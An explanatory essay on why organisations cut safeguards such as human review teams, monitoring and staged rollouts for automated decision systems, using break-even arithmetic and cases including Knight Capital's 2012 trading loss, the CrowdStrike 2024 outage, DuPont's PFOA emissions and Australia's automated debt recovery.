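# Why organisations cut safeguards against rare, severe failures in automated decision systems

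## What a safeguard costs and what it prevents

An automated decision system is software that makes or carries out decisions with little or no human action on each one. Banks use such systems to release payments, trading firms to place orders, governments to rule on benefit claims, and many kinds of companies to run AI agents, which take actions on a user's behalf. Organisations that run these systems usually also pay for safeguards, which are measures to prevent, catch or limit failures. Safeguards include testing before release, monitoring afterwards, staged rollouts that begin with a few customers, and procedures for stopping the system. Another is human oversight, which here means a team of people who watch the system's decisions and can correct or stop them. This team costs money every year, and eventually a manager has to decide whether to keep it.

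Most failures in an automated system are small, such as duplicating a payment or refusing a valid claim, and their cost is fairly steady from year to year. A severe failure is rare, but it costs many times as much as a year of the safeguard against it. In August 2012, a faulty software update at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, reactivated old code, and the firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) compares that loss with oversight costing $1 million to $5 million a year.

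The usual way to compare a safeguard's yearly cost with a loss that may never happen is to calculate the expected loss. This is the probability of each possible failure multiplied by its cost, summed over all possible failures. Tail risk is the part of that sum that comes from severe failures.

### A review team in numbers

Suppose that the review team costs $2 million a year, that a severe failure would cost $200 million, and that review lowers the probability of such a failure in any one year from 2% to 0.5%. These figures are hypothetical, but a loss of 100 times the yearly cost of review is plausible. Knight Capital's loss would be between 88 and 440 times the yearly cost of oversight, using Srivastava and Sah's range for that cost.

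The review team cuts the expected loss from $4 million a year to $1 million. It costs $2 million a year, less than the $3 million it is expected to save, so the manager should keep it.

Yet without the team, 98 years in 100 would pass without a severe failure, and the probability of ten such years in a row is 82%. A manager who cuts the team will most likely be able to point, a decade later, to $20 million saved and no harm done. The expected additional losses over that decade are $30 million, but that figure is an average over many possible decades, and the manager lives through only one. The team prevents one severe failure every 67 years on average, which is longer than anyone's career. Preventing each one costs about $133 million in salaries, a good price for avoiding a $200 million loss.

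It helps to know where the 0.5% comes from. Srivastava and Sah break expected loss into three factors: the probability that the system fails, the probability that a failure gets through and does harm, and the average size of the harm when it does. Applied to the example, a serious fault arises in 2% of years and the reviewers stop three out of four such faults in time. Their catch rate, the share of real faults that a safeguard detects in time, is then 75%, and the expected loss with review is 2% × 25% × $200 million, or $1 million. An organisation can work on each factor separately. Better testing makes faults rarer, while review stops more of them from doing harm. (The separation is cleaner on paper than in practice. Srivastava and Sah assume that the level of automation does not affect how often the system fails, and they acknowledge that a highly automated system may get more testing,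 or may meet more odd cases because it handles more decisions.)

### The break-even rule

The example generalises. Let *C* be the yearly cost of the safeguard, *L* the loss from a severe failure, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ the yearly probabilities of that failure without and with the safeguard. The safeguard is worth keeping if

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p*₀ − *p*₁ > *C* / *L*.

A safeguard is worth keeping if it lowers the yearly probability of failure by more than its cost divided by the loss. Here that threshold is $2 million divided by $200 million, or one percentage point, and the team lowers the probability by 1.5 percentage points.

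Now suppose the reviewers are worse, or the faults are harder to spot, so review lowers the probability only from 2% to 1.5%. The team then saves an expected $1 million a year and still costs $2 million. Cutting it is the right decision, and a manager who keeps it out of caution wastes money that could have gone to a better safeguard.

| | No review | Review that catches 75% of serious faults | Review that catches 25% |
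|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability of a severe failure | 2% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Expected loss per year | $4m | $1m | $3m |
| Cost of review per year | none | $2m | $2m |
| Total per year | $4m | $3m | $5m |
| Chance of ten years without a severe failure | 82% | 95% | 86% |

The two teams have the same salaries, and a decade without a disaster is the likely result with either team or with neither. A team is worth funding only if its catch rate is above one half, and nobody observes that rate directly. The rule depends on the difference between the probability of a disaster with the team and the probability without it, but an organisation can only be in one of those situations at a time.

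Expert estimates may not settle the matter either. Benoît and Dubra (2007) report in *The Problem of Prevention* that estimates of the chance of a catastrophic space shuttle failure ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 before Challenger exploded in 1986. They note that the lowest figure, which came from management, is hard to justify. Still, the estimates differed by a factor of a thousand for a machine that many engineers had studied closely. If the 2% in the example were too high by the same factor, even a flawless review team would save only $4,000 a year.

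One also cannot work out the probability of a failure from the cost of a single disaster. Srivastava and Sah try to do this for Knight Capital by treating its $440 million loss as the expected loss. Assuming a maximum exposure of $500 million and a 90% chance that a failure would do harm, they conclude that each software deployment had about a 98% chance of failing. But $440 million was one outcome, not an average, and a firm with those odds would have failed at almost every earlier release. Their broader point about oversight does not depend on this estimate. Against a loss of that size, oversight at $1 million to $5 million a year pays for itself if it lowers the yearly probability by 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, depending on its cost.

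That last calculation, which regulators call break-even analysis, works out how large the benefit would have to be instead of estimating it. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, recommends it to government agencies whenever they cannot quantify a rule's benefits, as with rules meant to prevent another financial crisis. One of his examples is an American requirement for rear-view cameras in new cars. The Department of Transportation expected it to cost $546 million to $620 million and could quantify benefits of only $265 million to $396 million. Sunstein reckons the shortfall was at least $200 million on most reasonable assumptions. The department went ahead anyway, citing among other things the anguish of parents who run over their own children, so the question becomes whether the unquantified benefits are worth the shortfall. Security agencies face the same difficulty with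 rare attacks. The Mercatus Center, an American research centre, records that the Transportation Security Administration ran break-even analyses for four attack scenarios when it had to justify a proposed rule.

A break-even figure is useful when the true value is plausibly well above or well below it. Sunstein suggests looking for upper and lower bounds, and for comparable cases in which somebody has already assigned a value. For the review team, that might mean asking how often similar firms have had severe failures, or planting faults in the system to see how many the reviewers find. When the plausible range includes values on both sides of the break-even figure, an honest analyst can only say that the team is worth its cost if it catches at least half of the serious faults. A manager who has to settle a budget would want a firmer answer, but this condition at least makes clear that the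 debate should be about how many serious faults the team catches.

Besides salaries, review has an opportunity cost, which is the output or revenue the organisation gives up because review slows the system down. If delay costs the firm another $1 million a year, the threshold rises to one and a half points and the good team in the example only just breaks even. An organisation can also usually choose how much review to fund. The Gordon–Loeb model of spending on computer security, which *Investing in Cybersecurity* summarises, also measures the benefit of security as the reduction in the firm's expected loss, and assumes that each further dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. On that assumption, a firm could be right to halve a team and wrong to abolish it. Finally, expected loss treats a 2% chance of losing $200 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $4 million, which is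 reasonable for a company that could absorb the larger loss. But Knight Capital's loss nearly exhausted its capital, and another company later acquired it. Owners who want their firm to survive therefore have reason to spend more on a safeguard than the rule implies.

### The cost that appears in the budget

The $2 million appears in the budget every year on its own line, with names attached, but the $3 million it saves does not appear at all. That saving is an average over possible failures, most of which would not have happened in a given year anyway, and when the team does prevent one, the day looks like any other. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) examines why improvement programmes in companies so often disappoint, and its title describes the consequence for people who do such work.

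Several other forces affect the decision, and most of them reinforce this asymmetry by favouring the cut. Automation can turn many small errors into a few large ones, so that rare, severe failures account for more of the expected loss. A clean record, meaning a period without a severe failure, is easy to mistake for proof of safety. Reviewers who rarely find anything look idle, and some of them do work badly, which makes the case for cutting them hard to dismiss. Accounting rules, pay and liability all affect who bears the losses from a failure. The pressure to cut also changes over the business cycle, and competition gives AI developers a reason to shorten testing.

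### Error and self-interest

Critics who say that organisations neglect rare disasters may be making either of two distinct claims. The first is that organisations misjudge their own interests and cut safeguards that would have paid for themselves. The second is that organisations correctly judge that they will benefit from cutting a safeguard, because somebody else will bear the loss.

The review team can illustrate both. If the firm would bear the whole $200 million loss, cutting the good team is an error that costs it an expected $1 million a year. If instead half the loss would fall on customers who cannot recover it, that half is an external cost, the part of a loss that falls on people outside the organisation that made the decision. The firm now compares $2 million in salaries with a loss of $100 million, so the team is worth keeping for the firm only if it lowers the yearly probability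 of the loss by at least two percentage points. The good team lowers it by one and a half. The firm therefore calculates correctly that cutting the team gains it an expected $0.5 million a year, while its customers lose an expected $1.5 million a year.

DuPont faced a decision with this structure in 1984, when it learned that PFOA, a toxic and very persistent chemical it used to make Teflon, had reached the drinking water of communities near its plant in West Virginia. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) reconstructs the choice from internal documents released in litigation. An incinerator to limit the emissions would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or $18.8 million in present value. The paper's deliberately low estimate of the health costs to the 70,000 people most exposed is $369 million, so for society the incinerator was plainly worth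 buying. DuPont did not buy it and more than doubled production.

The company's own sums looked different. It eventually paid more than $1 billion in settlements and related costs, but most of the money was due in 2005 and 2017, and discounted to 1984 it came to about $100 million. Dividing $18.8 million by $100 million gives a break-even probability of 19%. If DuPont's managers thought the chance of being caught and made to pay was lower than that, polluting without the incinerator was the better choice for shareholders. (The harm here was continuous and the uncertain event was detection, unlike a rare system failure, but the rule is the same.)

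Shapira and Zingales argue that the perceived chance must have been below 19%, because the lawsuits succeeded only through a run of unlikely events, including the involvement of a lawyer who had spent his career defending chemical companies and a legal doctrine that West Virginia's highest court had just adopted. They point out that four independent events with even odds would all happen only about 6% of the time. This part of the argument is weaker than the rest because it gives the odds of the particular route by which DuPont was caught, and a company can be caught in other ways. They also concede that they cannot confirm what probability the managers had in mind, and that the documents contain no clear evidence of a conscious decision to harm anyone. The case does show that a large, well-informed company could have made this choice without making a mistake.

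The people who bear the loss may be the ones the decision-maker is supposed to serve. Benoît and Dubra describe elected officials who decide how much to spend on flood defences and who care about re-election. Based on the historical record, the chance of a hurricane of the strongest category reaching the New Orleans area within four years was 2.4%. An official who neglected the levees could therefore expect to face the voters before anything went wrong. Benoît and Dubra call this a rational bet for the officials but a poor one in expected value, given the damage at stake. A manager who expects to change jobs within three years has much the same incentive to neglect safeguards, leaving the firm's owners to bear the risk.

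Some of the best evidence for error comes from the American housing boom. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested the common account of the 2008 financial crisis, that bankers knew the mortgages they were packaging and selling were bad but carried on because of the bonuses. It examined what mid-level managers in the mortgage securities business did with their own homes, where no bonus distorted the decision. Managers who foresaw a crash would have sold, or at least held back from buying more. Between 2004 and 2006 they instead increased their exposure to housing, through second homes and moves to more expensive ones. Their housing investments did significantly worse than those of comparison groups of lawyers and of stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders. The study had no data on the managers' other investments, so some may have hedged, and their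 choices about their own homes are weak evidence of how they viewed subprime borrowers. But the pattern is hard to reconcile with the managers knowing that a general crash was coming.

Econbrowser's *Understanding the housing bubble*, a blog post on these findings, describes a way to separate the two explanations. If the decision-makers would have done the same again with perfect foresight about their own bonuses and careers, the trouble lay in their incentives; if not, they had made a mistake. The test needs a small change for rare failures. Someone who knew that a severe failure would happen next March would keep the review team however weak the case for it had been, so a change of mind under perfect foresight may show only that a reasonable bet turned out badly. A better test is whether the manager would still cut the team knowing only the true probabilities. If so, the manager's interests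 differ from those of the people who bear the loss; if not, the manager made a mistake.

Mistaken beliefs and bad incentives often occur together, and Cheng and colleagues stress that they can reinforce each other. For example, a manager whose bonus depends on this year's costs has little reason to look hard for evidence that the risk is higher than it seems. According to Shapira and Zingales, DuPont repeatedly chose not to study its chemical further. The distinction still matters, because better estimates can correct a mistaken belief, but a firm that correctly judges cutting to be in its interest will keep cutting until it bears more of the loss.

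## How automation turns many small errors into a few large ones

A system that makes routine decisions can cause a failure like the $200 million one that the review team in the example above guards against. This is largely because people err separately, while software repeats the same error in every case it touches. If one clerk misreads a benefit claim, the clerk at the next desk may well get a similar one right. If a programmer writes the rule incorrectly, the software gets every such claim wrong until someone notices. Statisticians call errors like these correlated, meaning that one error makes others more likely.

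In *De-Risking Automated Decisions*, a guide for company boards and managers, Caetano, Davis and colleagues (2022) call this problem error replication. They point out that a person who regularly makes mistakes can harm only a limited number of customers, whereas one error in an automated system could affect all of them at once. Their evidence consists of cases that went wrong, so it cannot show how common the problem is, but some of the cases are large.

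In 2015, for example, the Australian government automated the recovery of welfare overpayments. Until then, staff had reviewed some of the mismatches between tax and welfare records and gathered more evidence before deciding that someone owed money. The new system sent recipients letters automatically and raised a debt against anyone who did not reply. It calculated debts as if people earned their income evenly over the year, which is often false for people with irregular work, so it made the same mistake in thousands of cases. After a class action, the government agreed to repay more than A$750 million and cancel more than A$1.7 billion in outstanding debts.

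### A million decisions a year

If an office's clerks make a million decisions a year and get 1% of them wrong, with each error independent of the others, the office makes about 10,000 errors a year, and the total hardly varies. For *n* independent decisions with error rate *p*, the standard deviation of the total (a measure of how far it typically differs from its average) is √(*np*(1 − *p*)), which here is about 100. In nearly every year the total is between 9,700 and 10,300.

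Now the office replaces the clerks with software that makes 2,000 ordinary errors a year. The software also has a 0.5% chance each year of a fault that corrupts 300,000 decisions. The fault adds an average of 1,500 errors a year, which brings the software's average to 3,500, about a third of the clerks' total. But in 199 years out of 200 the software makes about 2,000 errors, and in the remaining year it makes more than 300,000.

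| | Clerks | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in a typical year | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Average errors per year | 10,000 | 3,500 |
| Errors in the worst year in 200 | about 10,300 | more than 300,000 |
| Standard deviation | about 100 | about 21,000 |

A business case based on a typical year would put the saving at 8,000 errors, when the true average is 6,500. On these figures the exaggeration does little harm, because the office should automate either way. (The software would make more errors than the clerks, on average, only if the yearly chance of the fault were above 2.7%.) Planning from typical years does more harm later, when somebody has to decide how much to spend on safeguards. If each error costs $100 to put right, the ordinary errors cost $200,000 a year and the fault adds an expected $150,000. The fault therefore accounts for 43% of the expected loss, but a manager who plans from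 typical years would see no value in a safeguard against it, because it does not occur in a typical year.

The number of decisions a fault corrupts depends on how many decisions the system makes per day, what share of them the fault affects, and how many days pass before someone stops it. This office makes about 2,740 decisions a day, so a fault that affected all of them would take 110 days to corrupt 300,000. If monitoring stopped it within a week, it would corrupt about 19,000. The fault would add about 100 errors a year on average instead of 1,500, and the monitoring would save an expected $140,000 a year. In 199 years out of 200, though, the monitoring would not reduce the number of errors.

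Repetition also makes this kind of fault easier to find, if somebody is looking. If the fault affects 30% of cases, a reviewer who checks ten random decisions a day has a 97% chance of seeing at least one corrupted decision on the first day. Even a reviewer who recognises only half of the corrupted decisions has an 80% chance of catching one. The same reviewer would come across an ordinary error about once every 50 days. Checking a small sample therefore does little to reduce ordinary errors, but it could limit a large fault with very little work if the reviewer stays alert through long periods of finding almost nothing.

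The example treats clerks' errors as independent, but clerks share a manual and a trainer, so their errors are partly correlated. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors in any two decisions, the standard deviation becomes √(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)). With a million decisions, a correlation of only 0.001 raises it from 100 to about 3,100. In the software example, the correlation is about 0.13. An office working from a misprinted manual therefore differs from faulty software only in degree, because some clerks will question or misread the manual and all of them work more slowly than a computer.

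When errors arrive together, the cost per error could fall, because the organisation can correct the rule once and rerun all the affected cases. It could also rise steeply if the organisation cannot handle 300,000 complaints or cannot afford the bill.

### Where automation enters the expected loss

Srivastava and Sah write their three factors as a formula for the expected loss per decision:

expected loss = *P*(*F*) × *P*(*H* | *F*, *A*) × *E*[*S* | *H*].

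Here *F* is a failure, *H* is harm, *S* is the severity of that harm, and *A* is the level of automation, from 0 to 1. The second term is the probability that a failure causes harm at a given level of automation.

The degree of automation, *A*, is the highest of a system's scores on who makes the decision, how hard it is for a person to override, and how slowly failures come to light. A system in which people approve each decision could therefore count as highly automated if its failures take months to detect.

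Srivastava and Sah prove that the second term equals the probability that a failed output takes effect. An organisation can influence and measure this probability through, for example, how quickly staff can halt the system. The proof assumes that every failed output that takes effect does harm. This is a strong assumption, since a lender that approves a loan by mistake may still be repaid.

One worked example uses invented figures for a lender that handles 1,000 applications a month. A technical failure occurs in 3% of them, and each failure that takes effect causes an average of $50,000 in harm. Full automation lets 85% of failures take effect, for an expected loss of $1,275,000 a month. Human review reduces that share to 15% and the expected loss to $225,000, so if review costs $100,000 a month, the lender is $950,000 a month better off with it.

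The formula gives only an average, which is a limitation for severe failures. Without review, the lender has about 25 harmful failures a month. One fault per decade that ruined about 3,000 loans would produce the same average, but the lender would have to absorb roughly $150 million at once.

Automation also affects the loss only through the second term. In the million-decision example, much of its effect is on severity, because a single fault can spoil 300,000 decisions before anyone stops it. Srivastava and Sah hold severity fixed when they calculate automation's effect. They list this among their open questions and note that an AI agent's failures can compound over several actions.

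They also argue that organisations spend too much on improving their models and too little on oversight. The formula alone does not support this. It multiplies three numbers, so the saving from reducing one by a percentage point depends on the other two. The more failures get through, the more valuable it is to prevent them from arising. Their conclusion also requires that the first dollars spent on oversight reduce harm steeply. That is plausible for an organisation with almost no oversight, but it needs to be measured.

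Srivastava and Sah leave testing the framework on data to future work. They estimate that a proper test would need more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them from systems with little automation, and a count of the deployments the incidents came from. Existing databases tend to capture conspicuous failures, and most do not record how automated the system was.

### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital's loss, mentioned earlier, began with a small error. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, puts the loss at more than $460 million, slightly above the figure that Srivastava and Sah use. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

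Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to the market. It still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function used a counter to detect when it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the function. In July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on the old function.

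On 1 August, customer orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server, which sent orders to the market without registering that it had already filled the customer orders. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades, about 19,000 per order. At one point staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which then began running the old function too.

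Knight lacked several safeguards that might have prevented this. It did not require a second technician to check the installation, and the SEC concluded that a "simple double-check" could have averted the event. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to anything that could stop the router. The firm relied instead on people watching a screen that did not display the limits.

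Knight did have one relevant safeguard, a staged rollout in which it installed the new code on a few servers at a time. This did not help because the code was for a trading programme that began only on 1 August, and the server Knight had missed showed no problems until orders for that programme arrived.

A double-check would have cost very little. If a second technician spent four hours checking a release every week, it would cost about $93,000 a year at the $448 an hour that the SEC (2025) uses for in-house compliance work. Automatic limits on trading would have cost more. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (SEC, 2010), which introduced the rule that Knight later broke, estimated an average of $51,000 per firm to set up the technology and about $47,000 a year to maintain it. The SEC acknowledged that these averages were low because most firms already had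 most of the controls. Building a system from scratch would cost about $270,000. Firms and others who commented on the proposal gave annual figures from $500,000 to more than $2 million, and some objected that the checks would also slow trading.

Knight handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, so the higher figures are probably closer to what it would have paid. Controls costing $2 million a year would break even if they lowered the yearly probability of a loss this size by 0.43 percentage points.

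The loss should be compared with the cost of a whole set of checks, rather than the double-check alone, because nobody knew before August 2012 which check Knight would need. Most of them might never have caught anything serious, but even the cost of the full set is small compared with the loss.

As far as the order shows, Knight had never put these safeguards in place, so it did not cut them. Its compliance review did not consider whether the router might malfunction, and concluded that the firm's controls satisfied the rule. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Since Knight bore the trading loss itself, the missing safeguards look much more like a misjudgement than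 a decision to leave the risk to others.

### CrowdStrike, 2024

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike released an update that sent more than 8 million Windows computers into a loop of restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs on customers' machines, looks for signs of an attack and can block the attack automatically. The company regularly sends it new patterns to look for.

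CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of pattern that was defined with 21 fields, although the software on customers' machines supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This caused no trouble for months because every pattern of this type had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field. One of the patterns released on 19 July had a specific value there, so the software tried to read a 21st value that did not exist. Because part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed.

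CrowdStrike's development tests, a stress test and an automatic validator had all missed the mismatch, and four earlier patterns of the same type had worked normally. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists those earlier releases among the company's reasons for trusting the new one. But the tests and the earlier patterns all used a wildcard in the last field, and the validator assumed that the software would supply 21 values. Safeguards can therefore have correlated errors too. If three checks each miss one fault in ten, together they will miss one in a thousand if their errors are independent, but one in ten if they all miss the same faults.

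Customers had bought Falcon as a safeguard against attacks, but Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) observes that it ended up concentrating risk. Parametrix, which provides insurance against outages, monitors more than 6,000 software and IT companies. About 300 of them report a service interruption on an ordinary workday, and 700 did on 19 July. A company that replaces its own reviewers with a widely used monitoring service may likewise have fewer faults in most years but take on a small chance that the service fails for everyone at once.

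CrowdStrike did not release pattern updates in stages, although it did so for new versions of the Falcon software, which went first to its own machines and then to early adopters. It withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes. If it had first sent the update to 1% of the affected machines and stopped when they began to crash, about 80,000 computers would have failed instead of 8 million. Unlike Knight's dormant code, this fault appeared soon after the update arrived, so a staged release would very probably have revealed it.

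Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), a press release issued five days after the outage, estimates direct losses of $5.4 billion to the Fortune 500, excluding Microsoft. It counts 124 of the other 499 companies as affected, with average losses ranging from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. These figures come from a model, not from the companies' accounts, and Parametrix sells insurance against outages, so it has some interest in a high estimate. But the estimate leaves out smaller companies and knock-on effects, so the total loss may well have been higher.

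Neither of CrowdStrike's reports gives a cost for staged release. The engineering was probably affordable, since the company already had a similar process for its software and reported that it had added stages for pattern updates within 18 days of the outage. Delay may cost more than the engineering, because pattern updates let Falcon respond quickly to new kinds of attack, and staged release makes customers outside the first group wait for them. Even if engineering and delay together cost $50 million a year, a deliberately high guess, staged release would be worth having if it lowered the yearly probability of a $5.4 billion loss by about 0.9 percentage points.

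That calculation includes everyone's losses, but the $5.4 billion fell on other companies, and Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of it. CrowdStrike risked losing customers, but unless it also expected to compensate them, it could leave most of their loss out of its own calculation as an external cost.

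## What years without a failure show

CrowdStrike trusted its faulty update partly because four earlier patterns of the same type had caused no problems. A clean record like this is often the only direct evidence an organisation has about a rare failure. Longer records are stronger evidence, but most are far too short to prove much.

### The rule of three

Suppose a failure has probability *p* in each period and the periods are independent. The chance of *n* clean periods in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is so high that this chance falls below 5%, the clean record would be a surprising piece of luck, and statisticians usually treat such values as ruled out. The highest value that survives, known as the 95% upper bound, solves

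(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, and states it for *n* above 30. For shorter records, solving the equation exactly is better.

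| Clean periods | 3/*n* | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 53% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 24 | 12.5% | 11.7% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |

CrowdStrike's four clean releases were therefore compatible with a failure rate of one in two. Before Challenger, NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing one. That record ruled out a risk above about 12% per flight, but it was almost useless for choosing between the estimates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000.

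Showing that a system's yearly risk of failure is below 1% takes about 300 system-years without a failure (the number of systems multiplied by the years each has run). One system would need 300 years. Thirty similar systems could provide the same evidence in ten years, but only if they fail independently, and systems that share a supplier's software may all fail on the same day. The systems also have to stay roughly the same throughout, because years of running an old version are weak evidence about a new one.

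Using an upper bound as an estimate, however, leads to absurd budgets. After ten years without a failure, multiplying the 26% bound by the $200 million loss in the running example gives an expected loss of $52 million a year, enough to justify 26 review teams. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that deliberately conservative figures can backfire in this way when used in later decisions. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism.

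The alternative is to start from a prior, a set of beliefs about the risk before seeing the record, and update it. When the record is short, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. If every annual probability of failure seems equally likely at first, the best estimate after *n* years without a failure is 1/(*n* + 2), or 8.3% after ten years. Another common prior, the Jeffreys prior, gives 4.5%. Both were designed to assume as little as possible, yet the first gives nearly twice the expected loss of the second. An organisation is better off basing its prior on what it knows about similar systems elsewhere.

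### Ten clean years in the running example

In the running example, the probability of ten years without a failure is 95% with the good review team (a yearly risk of 0.5%) and 82% with no team (a yearly risk of 2%). The ratio of these probabilities, 1.16 to 1, measures how strongly the record favours the lower risk. Someone who thought the two risks equally likely beforehand should now give the lower one a probability of 54%.

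Each further year without a severe failure multiplies the odds that the annual risk is 0.5% rather than 2% by 1.015, so it would take 197 such years to reach 20 to 1. A single severe failure would cancel out 91 of those years, because failures are four times as common at 2% as at 0.5%.

The manager has a harder problem than this, because the break-even rule depends on how much the team lowers the risk. For example, two firms might both have reviewers. In the first, serious faults arise in 2% of years and the reviewers stop three out of four. In the second, serious faults arise in 0.5% of years and the reviewers stop none. Both firms have a severe failure in 0.5% of years, so they are equally likely to go any given number of years without one. Yet the first team saves an expected $3 million a year and the second saves nothing.

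Counting the serious faults that reviewers stopped would help to tell the two apart, but there may be none. Even in the first firm, the chance that any serious fault arises in ten years is only 18%.

### When a few incidents carry most of the loss

Firms have more data on small incidents than on severe failures, so an analyst might estimate the expected loss from a log of all incidents. This works well if losses are similar in size, but badly if their distribution has a heavy tail, meaning a few very large losses make up much of the total.

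The Pareto distribution is the usual mathematical example. In it, the probability that a loss exceeds *x* is (*m*/*x*)^α, where *m* is the smallest possible loss and a lower exponent α makes very large losses more common. The loss that only a fraction *u* of incidents exceed is then *m* × *u*^(−1/α). Integrating this from 0 to *q*, and dividing by the same integral from 0 to 1, gives the share of the expected loss that comes from the largest fraction *q* of incidents:

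share = *q*^(1 − 1/α).

If α is 1.1, the largest 1% of incidents account for about 66% of the expected loss (0.01^0.091). A log of 50 incidents has about a 60% chance of containing none of them (0.99^50).

Suppose the smallest incident costs $10,000. Half of all incidents then cost less than $19,000, while the average is $110,000 and an incident in the largest 1% costs at least $658,000. If a log happens to contain none of the largest 1%, the average cost of its incidents will be about $38,000. An analyst could reasonably multiply that average by the number of incidents per year, but the result would be about a third of the true expected loss.

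The exponent is an assumption here, and a lot depends on it. With α at 1.5, the largest 1% carry only 22% of the loss. A log of 50 incidents cannot settle the matter, since the standard error of an estimate of α is about α/√*n*, or 0.16 in this case. A firm whose true exponent was 1.1 could easily get an estimate anywhere between 0.8 and 1.4. At 1.4 the share is 27%, while at 1 or below the distribution has no finite average at all. (Actual losses have a ceiling, because a firm can only lose so much. A ceiling of $200 million in this example lowers the share from 66% to 48%.)

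### How sound inference can lead to too little care

Years without a failure should lower anyone's estimate of the risk a little, which makes a safeguard worth less. In a model that Benoît and Dubra build on this observation, people who reason correctly from those years end up taking too little care.

In each period of the model, a serious fault may arise with a fixed but unknown probability. The decision-maker spends money on care, which makes a fault less likely to cause an accident, and then sees whether a fault arose. If none did, the decision-maker lowers their estimate of that probability. They then spend less on care if each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, and if care reduces the risk more when faults are more likely. A review team that stops a fixed share of faults meets the second condition, because it prevents more accidents when there are more faults.

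Whether the decline is a mistake depends on the true probability, which nobody in the model knows. Benoît and Dubra therefore compare an expert who sets the standard of care with an agent who carries it out. The expert can easily give the agent an average estimate, such as 2% a year, but finds it hard to convey how much evidence supports it. The agent is therefore less certain of the same estimate and revises it faster.

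The running example can show how much this matters. Suppose the expert's 2% is as firm as if it came from two serious faults in 100 years of operation, while the manager holds it only as firmly as if it came from 0.2 faults in ten years. Each clean year adds one year to both records and no faults. (Formally, both beliefs are beta distributions, which Benoît and Dubra also use.)

| | Expert | Manager |
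|---|---|---|
| Estimated yearly chance of a serious fault at the start | 2% | 2% |
| The same after ten clean years | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| Estimated yearly saving from a team that stops 75% of faults | $2.7m | $1.5m |
| Decision if the team costs $2m | keep | cut |

The manager would cut the team after six years without a serious fault, and the expert only after more than fifty. If the true rate of serious faults is 2% a year, the manager has an 89% chance of reaching that point. Neither has made an error in reasoning. Benoît and Dubra prove that, after enough periods without a fault, the same thing happens even if the agent initially thought the risk was higher than the expert did.

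The gap between expert and agent should be widest for new technologies, because people have the least experience on which to base their estimates. Airlines have a long record of both flights and crashes, but commercial nuclear power had had no accident before 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. Benoît and Dubra quote the commission that investigated the accident, which found that the belief in the plants' safety had become "a conviction" over years without harm to the public. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Challenger commission, found the same reasoning at NASA, which treated earlier flights with a known risk as a reason to accept that risk again.

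These two cases support the model less firmly than they seem to, because both commissions wrote after an accident, when almost any level of care would have looked too low. The model also judges care "too little" only by the expert's standard, so if the expert is overconfident, the agent may be right to spend less. Its strongest point is that telling a manager "the risk is 2%" omits how much evidence supports the figure and how many years without a failure it should take to change it. Staff turnover can also remove that information, and banks may relax their lending for this reason as memories of the last crisis fade.

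The model probably understates the problem in one respect, because it assumes that the manager sees every fault, including those that the safeguard stopped. If reviewers correct a serious fault and nobody tells the manager, the manager counts that year as one without a serious fault.

### Learning the odds from outcomes

In experiments where people learn from outcomes rather than reading the odds, they tend to choose as if rare events were less likely than they are. Prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of risky choice, holds that people give small probabilities more weight than they deserve, which seems to imply that managers would spend too much on safeguards. But the evidence for this part of the theory came mostly from people who had read the odds.

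Barron and Erev (2003) asked people to choose repeatedly between two unmarked buttons. One always took away 3 points, while the other took away 32 points a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing. The sure loss is slightly smaller on average, at 3 points against 3.2, like a safeguard that is just worth its price. People still chose the risky button 60% of the time over 400 rounds, according to Barron and Yechiam (2009) in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*.

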